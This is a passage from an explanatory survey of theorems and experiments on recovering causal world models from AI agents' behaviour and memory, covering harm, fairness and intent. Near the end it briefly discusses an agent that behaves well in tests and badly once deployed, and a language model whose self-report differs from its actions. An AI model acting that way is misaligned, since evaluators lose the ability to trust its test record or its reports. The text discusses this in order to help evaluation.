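The method found the correct direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing, when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any change. The error appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret, so the average case was better than the theoretical worst case.

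This shows the method can work with a fairly careless agent in a very small environment. In the simulation, the method started with the list of variables and the utility function, and the agent was a short program that already had the best policy. The result doesn't show how well anyone could recover a causal model from a trained neural network.

### What "has learned" means

According to Richens and Everitt, the agent has learned a policy for every change, and these policies together are "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Anyone who has the policies, knows the utility function and can do the calculations can recover the model. This doesn't mean that the network stores the model in a readable form or uses it to reason.

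For example, an agent could play the guessing game perfectly by storing the three switch points in the table and the guess to make on each side of them. These numbers contain the same information as the probabilities and reveal the arrow from Z to X, but nothing in the agent's memory looks like a probability or an arrow. If the rules changed so that a correct guess of 0 earned three times the reward, the agent would have enough information to find the best policy, by Theorem 3. But it might have no procedure for finding it, in which case it would keep using the old switch points.

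Defenders of the stronger reading could reply that an agent can't store a separate answer for every possible change, because there are infinitely many mixtures. It must produce its answers in some compact way, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This argument makes an internal model plausible but doesn't prove that the agent has one, because the switch points in the guessing game are also compact.

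Richens and Everitt suggest that if an agent controls a system well enough under enough changes, we can always extract an understandable causal model of that system, even if the agent is a black box. They present their result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. That theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and the function could be trivial.

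Evidence that networks store usable models has to come from looking inside them. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which a network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

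A causal model recovered from an agent's policies may be enough for the behavioural test of intention, which depends only on how the agent's policy would change. But an investigator who wants to read an agent's plans from its weights needs a model that the agent stores in a form people can find.

### Counterfactuals and mistaken beliefs

Richens and Everitt also claim that sufficiently capable agents must have learned causal models that can support the formal definitions of harm, intent and incentives. The claim needs a further condition for harm, because counterfactual harm generally depends on more information than a causal Bayesian network contains.

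The network is enough to calculate harm if it includes the hidden facts that determine what happens to each person. In the earlier medical example, treatment 2 harms patients who are both allergic to it and robust enough to recover untreated. Suppose an agent could choose the best treatment after any mixture of local changes to allergy, robustness and resistance. It would have to know how often allergy and robustness occur together, and we could use that to calculate the harm its policies cause. An agent that adapts only to changes in recorded facts, such as patients' ages, might know only the survival rates.

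The theorems also recover a model of the real environment, whereas judgements about intention depend on what the agent believes. An agent that adapts almost perfectly has beliefs that nearly match the real environment, but someone like Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle, does not. An agent with a false belief of this kind will adapt badly to some changes, so the theorems don't apply to it, even though these are the cases in which an investigator most needs to know what the agent believed.

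### Agents that aren't told what has changed

In the theorems, the agent receives a description of each change as an input. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, point out that an observer can then recover the causal model by querying the agent with different inputs. A deployed agent often has to work out for itself what has changed, so they ask what it must keep in memory to do that.

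Suppose two mazes look the same at a junction, but the agent should turn left in one and right in the other. A wrong turn lowers the agent's reward by 1, the agent always reaches the junction, and its regret is at most 0.1 in either maze. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, it must turn left at least 90% of the time in the first maze and at most 10% in the second. Since the junction looks the same in both, this difference must come from the agent's memory. The probability distributions over its memory states in the two mazes must therefore differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

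The agent only has to remember which maze it is in, which is much less than a causal model. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the agent's memory also contains enough information to estimate the values of actions for a rich set of extra goals, one can decode from it an approximate model of how each environment immediately responds to actions. Good performance in several environments doesn't by itself guarantee that the memory contains this information.

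Richens and Everitt could reply that their theorems still apply to agents that adapt without being told about the change, because such an agent would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information. An observer could therefore recover the causal model from the agent's policies. But if the agent has to explore first, those policies may depend on data from the changed environment. The recovered model would then reflect what the agent can find out, which may be more than it knew beforehand.

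### Decisions that affect the environment

Robots move things and recommenders change their readers. Researchers call such tasks mediated, because a decision affects utility partly by way of the environment. Richens and Everitt expected their first two theorems to extend to these tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a result of this kind. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out an algorithm for recovering the model and lists nine assumptions. The most restrictive are these:

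- The agent follows an optimal policy after every mixture of local interventions. The workshop version leaves agents with some regret to future work.
- The observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved.
- The decision also affects utility directly, and no decision is best for every combination of utility's other direct causes.

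The workshop version includes a game in which the agent has to guess a hidden variable A, and its decision affects another variable B. The observer wants to know whether B affects A. The algorithm fixes B at 0 and then at 1, and finds the agent's switch point each time. The chance that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1, so B affects A.

The algorithm doesn't recover the decision's effect on B, so the observer has to supply it. An invented example shows why one can't simply drop this assumption. A program earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a student will pass. Hearing the prediction may affect the student.

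| Prediction | Chance of passing in world 1 | Chance of passing in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Fail | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Predicting "fail" makes the student less likely to pass in world 1 but has no effect in world 2. In both worlds, though, predicting "pass" has an expected utility 0.5 higher than predicting "fail" (0.9 against 0.4 in world 1, and 0.75 against 0.25 in world 2). If we make the student fail with probability q whatever the prediction, the program should switch to "fail" at q = 1/3 in both worlds. The best prediction is also the same in both worlds under every other mixture of local interventions on the result, because it depends only on the sum of the two chances of passing, which is 1.5 in each world.

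The program can therefore adapt perfectly without knowing whether its predictions affect students. An analyst of its incentives needs to find out whether they do, because the program has an instrumental control incentive on the result in world 1 but not in world 2.

Tasks with many steps partly avoid the problem. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the decision at the previous step as an ordinary variable with a fixed policy, so the algorithm can recover effects that appear one step later. The observer then has to supply only the effects that appear within the same step. This works if the environment follows the same rules at every step. In their example, an agent controls a farm's irrigation, and if we studied it only on two days in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated, we would wrongly conclude that irrigation never affects soil moisture.

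The same approach applies to several agents. If one agent adapts optimally and the others follow fixed policies, an observer can learn the causal model from the adaptive agent's policies and use it to find the best policies for the others. However, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The assumption that no decision is best for every combination of utility's other direct causes excludes many ordinary tasks. In one of the workshop version's examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler and is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using the sprinkler. For any given wetness of the grass, leaving the sprinkler off is best, so this task doesn't meet the assumption. The version of the one-reader recommender where clicks are 1 + D + 2O doesn't meet it either, because the political post gets more clicks than the apolitical one whatever the reader's opinion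 is.

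## What can be inferred from an agent's performance or from one environment

Recovering a causal model from an agent that adapts to every local intervention requires knowing what the agent would do after each one. Nobody knows this about a real system. A developer may know only that an agent usually completes long tasks in one environment, or may have only a log of its decisions there. Weaker evidence lets an observer conclude less about the agent's model of the world and about what the agent will do when something changes.

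### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

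The simplest goals are to reach a certain state next, or to reach it eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

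The main theorem states that for any n above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5, a perfect agent with a maximum goal depth of 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the limit on the error rises to 0.22. With the same δ and a depth of 1,001, the limit falls back to 0.07. An agent that meets the bound set by δ for very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

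The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 can be as high as 0.0045, more than four times P. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a competent agent has learned the probabilities of one-in-a-thousand outcomes, which may include the accidents that worry its designers most.

### Recovering the transition probabilities

To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent must return to s and take action a N times, which makes a goal of depth 2N + 1. It succeeds in one of two ways:

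- It starts with action a, and s′ follows at most k times.
- It starts with a different action b, and s′ follows more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which result it is betting on. The observer raises k until the agent switches to "at most k". A perfect agent switches at the median number of times s′ would occur, which is close to N × P.

Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 10. The chance that s′ occurs at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times is 0.65, so a perfect agent switches at k = 3. The algorithm subtracts one half from k and divides by N, giving an estimate of 0.25. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. If N is 100, a perfect agent switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

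The proof only requires the agent to meet the bound on goals of this form. These goals are bets on how often something will happen, so it isn't surprising that good choices reveal the frequencies. An agent that is good at everyday tasks might handle such bets badly, and the theorem would then imply nothing about it. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough.

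They also give an alternative method that uses streaks. The observer offers the agent a choice between n successes in a row and k failures in a row, where a success means reaching s′. If P is 0.8, 20 successes in a row have a 1.2% chance, two failures in a row have a 4% chance, and three have a 0.8% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from the failures to the successes at k = 3. Solving P²⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.81. This method is easier to implement but has weaker error bounds.

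Richens and colleagues tested the streak method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
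| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked well when the average failure rate was low. Increasing the depth beyond 100 hardly helped, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' imperfect knowledge. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

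These agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model without looking inside the agent, but not that a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

Like the theorems in the previous section, this one recovers a model of the real environment, not the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, with the same error bound, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

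### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound when n is 1, and a second theorem shows that no better method could provide one. The second theorem covers agents whose goals are always to reach some set of states immediately after their first action.

Suppose an agent has one try to light a lamp, and either of two buttons may work. If it presses the left button, we learn that this button is at least as likely to work as the right one. But the agent would make the same choice whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. We can learn more from goals with several steps, because they can make the agent bet on whether the left button will work more than five times in ten, and the best bet depends on the actual probability.

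The observer in the earlier guessing game could learn a hidden probability from an agent's single decisions, but only by disturbing the environment. In a fixed environment, a one-step agent only needs to know which action is best.

### Causal arrows within a state

Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities can leave causal questions open. Suppose a state consists of two variables, X and Z, and a certain action always leads to these results:

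| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| X = 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

This environment has the same probabilities as the two-variable example in the previous section, and they fit either direction of causation. An agent can plan for any goal in it without knowing the direction. The direction starts to matter when someone intervenes on X or Z.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, but they leave open exactly how much the latter requires. Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they give the effects of the agent's own actions. An analyst who recovered them could predict what an action would do on average, but may also need to know the arrow's direction to find out whether the agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z.

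### Agents that have to work out where they are

The earlier maze example, in which an agent has to remember which of two mazes it is in, is a special case of a theorem by Yamin and colleagues. The general version allows for junctions that the agent may not reach and for rewards that count less the later they come. Let

- ε be the agent's maximum regret in each environment,
- ρ be the lowest probability with which any nearly optimal agent reaches the junction,
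- g be the loss from a wrong turn there,
- γ be the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward.

If the agent reaches the junction after t steps in one environment and t′ steps in the other, its memory distributions at the junction must differ by at least

1 − ε / (ργ^t g) − ε / (ργ^t′ g),

on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

In the maze example, where ε was 0.1 and ρ, g and γ were all 1, the minimum difference was 0.8. If ρ is instead 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the junction comes after five steps, the minimum falls to 0.32. If the junction comes after ten steps, the formula no longer requires any difference, because a mistake that late lowers the agent's return so little that the agent can make it often and still count as nearly optimal.

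Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target is up or down, but the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half the episodes. A network without memory reached the target in only 19% of episodes. It would have succeeded half the time by always trying one control, but it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes because they could try one direction and turn back if it was wrong.

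A simple classifier then predicted from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was no better than chance for any network. On later visits, its accuracy was at least 97% for the networks with memory and still at chance for the one without.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't quite meet its conditions. The theorem measures regret against an agent that knows which environment it is in. Nothing in the corridor shows how the controls work, so every agent has to guess at the fork, and no agent can have low enough regret in both environments for the theorem to apply.

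In the earlier result about decoding a model from memory, the decoded transition probabilities are off by at most about twice the error in the action values predicted from the memory. In the experiment, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

The argument about memory also applies to an agent that behaves well in tests and badly in use. If the two situations look the same to the agent when it decides, but it reliably acts differently in them, its memory must differ between them. An evaluator could look for that difference with access to the agent's internal activity, but not from its behaviour in the tests alone.

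### Predicting choices after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an outside observer who has data from only one environment. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal SCM, and that this SCM correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the agent was trained. Many SCMs can meet this condition and still make different predictions about other environments.

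In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common kinds. Blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1, and the treatments don't affect it. Each pair in the table gives the result of treatment A and then treatment B, where 1 means the patient does well.

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Usual results (A, B) | Results if blood pressure is set to 1, model 1 | Results if blood pressure is set to 1, model 2 |
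|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the original environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B whichever model it has. Now suppose it treats patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. According to model 1, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%, so an AI with this model still chooses B. According to model 2, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so an AI with this model switches to A. We can't tell from the AI's record in the original environment which treatment it will choose for these patients.

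The record does set some limits. Patients whose blood pressure was already 1 respond as before, while the others might all do well or all do badly. After the change, a treatment's success rate must therefore lie between

P(Y = 1, Z = 1) and P(Y = 1, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0),

where Y is the outcome under that treatment and Z is the original blood pressure. This gives 20% to 80% for A and 40% to 100% for B. B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

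The limits are narrower when the change affects fewer people. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and 80% of those patients did well on B and 50% on A. After the change, B would succeed in 72% to 82% of cases and A in 45% to 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* repeats the original calculation under other assumptions. An observer can predict the choice only if the range excludes zero.

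| Situation | Possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure set to 1, and the AI's model fits the data exactly | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same change, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same change, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| A new population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons (range for those patients) | −0.55 to 1 |
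| An unspecified change in what determines blood pressure | −1 to 1 |

In the last case the data do not help, and the paper proves that this is true of any agent that knows only that something has changed. Data from other environments can narrow the range, as can causal knowledge. If blood pressure and the outcome had no hidden common cause, and the AI's model reflected this, outcomes for patients with a natural blood pressure of 1 would be a reliable guide to outcomes for everyone else. All of these patients do well on B and half do well on A, so the AI would choose B.

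### The unfairness and harm an agent expects

An observer can infer even less from the same data about whether the agent expects its decisions to be unfair. The paper defines the counterfactual fairness gap as the change in expected utility, under the agent's own model, if people in one group had belonged to another. If the group's average utility is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so an observer can never use these data to show that the agent expects to be unfair, or that it expects to be nearly fair.

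The paper also considers direct discrimination, the effect of changing the group while holding all other recorded variables fixed. It claims that behaviour can limit the possible values of this effect, but by its own formula the range of possible values is at least 1 wide and always includes zero. To narrow this range, an observer has to add causal assumptions, such as that nothing else influences both group membership and the outcome.

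The results for harm are more useful. For a yes-or-no outcome, the counterfactual harm gap Ω is the probability, by the agent's model, that the person does badly under decision a but would have done well under the default ā. If p and p̄ are the success rates of a and ā, then

max(0, p̄ − p) ≤ Ω ≤ min(p̄, 1 − p).

These are the same limits that a randomised trial sets on the share of patients a treatment harms. (The version of June 2025 prints a different formula, which can't be right. If both decisions always succeeded, it would put the harm at 1, although nobody could be worse off.)

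For treatment B with A as the default, p is 0.6 and p̄ is 0.4, so the expected harm is between 0 and 0.4. Taking blood pressure into account halves the upper limit to 0.2, because B works for every patient whose blood pressure is 1. The limits are tight enough to be useful when the chosen decision almost always succeeds or the default almost always fails. If both succeed half the time, the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

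A change in the environment can make the harm of B much less certain. In the original environment, the harm of B is 0.2 in both models, since only the third kind of patient would have done better on A. When blood pressure is set to 1, the harm of B is zero in model 1 and 0.6 in model 2.

### What good test results leave open

An evaluator who tested the medical AI on ordinary patients would get the same results with either model, however many patients took part. Testing it on patients who take the blood pressure drug would show how it treats them. But evaluators would have to anticipate every such change, and unexpected ones may occur after deployment.

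The paper also makes the generous assumption that the evaluator has data on the results of every decision, including bad ones. An agent that behaved perfectly throughout its tests would never make the bad decisions, so its log would contain no evidence of their results.

However, the limits cover every model that fits the data, even contrived ones. Training might make some models much more likely than others, and an evaluator who knew which ones could make a better prediction. The evaluator would have to learn this from something other than the agent's behaviour in the tests. The evaluator could also ask a language model what it would do after a change, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* warns that the answer may not match what the language model does.
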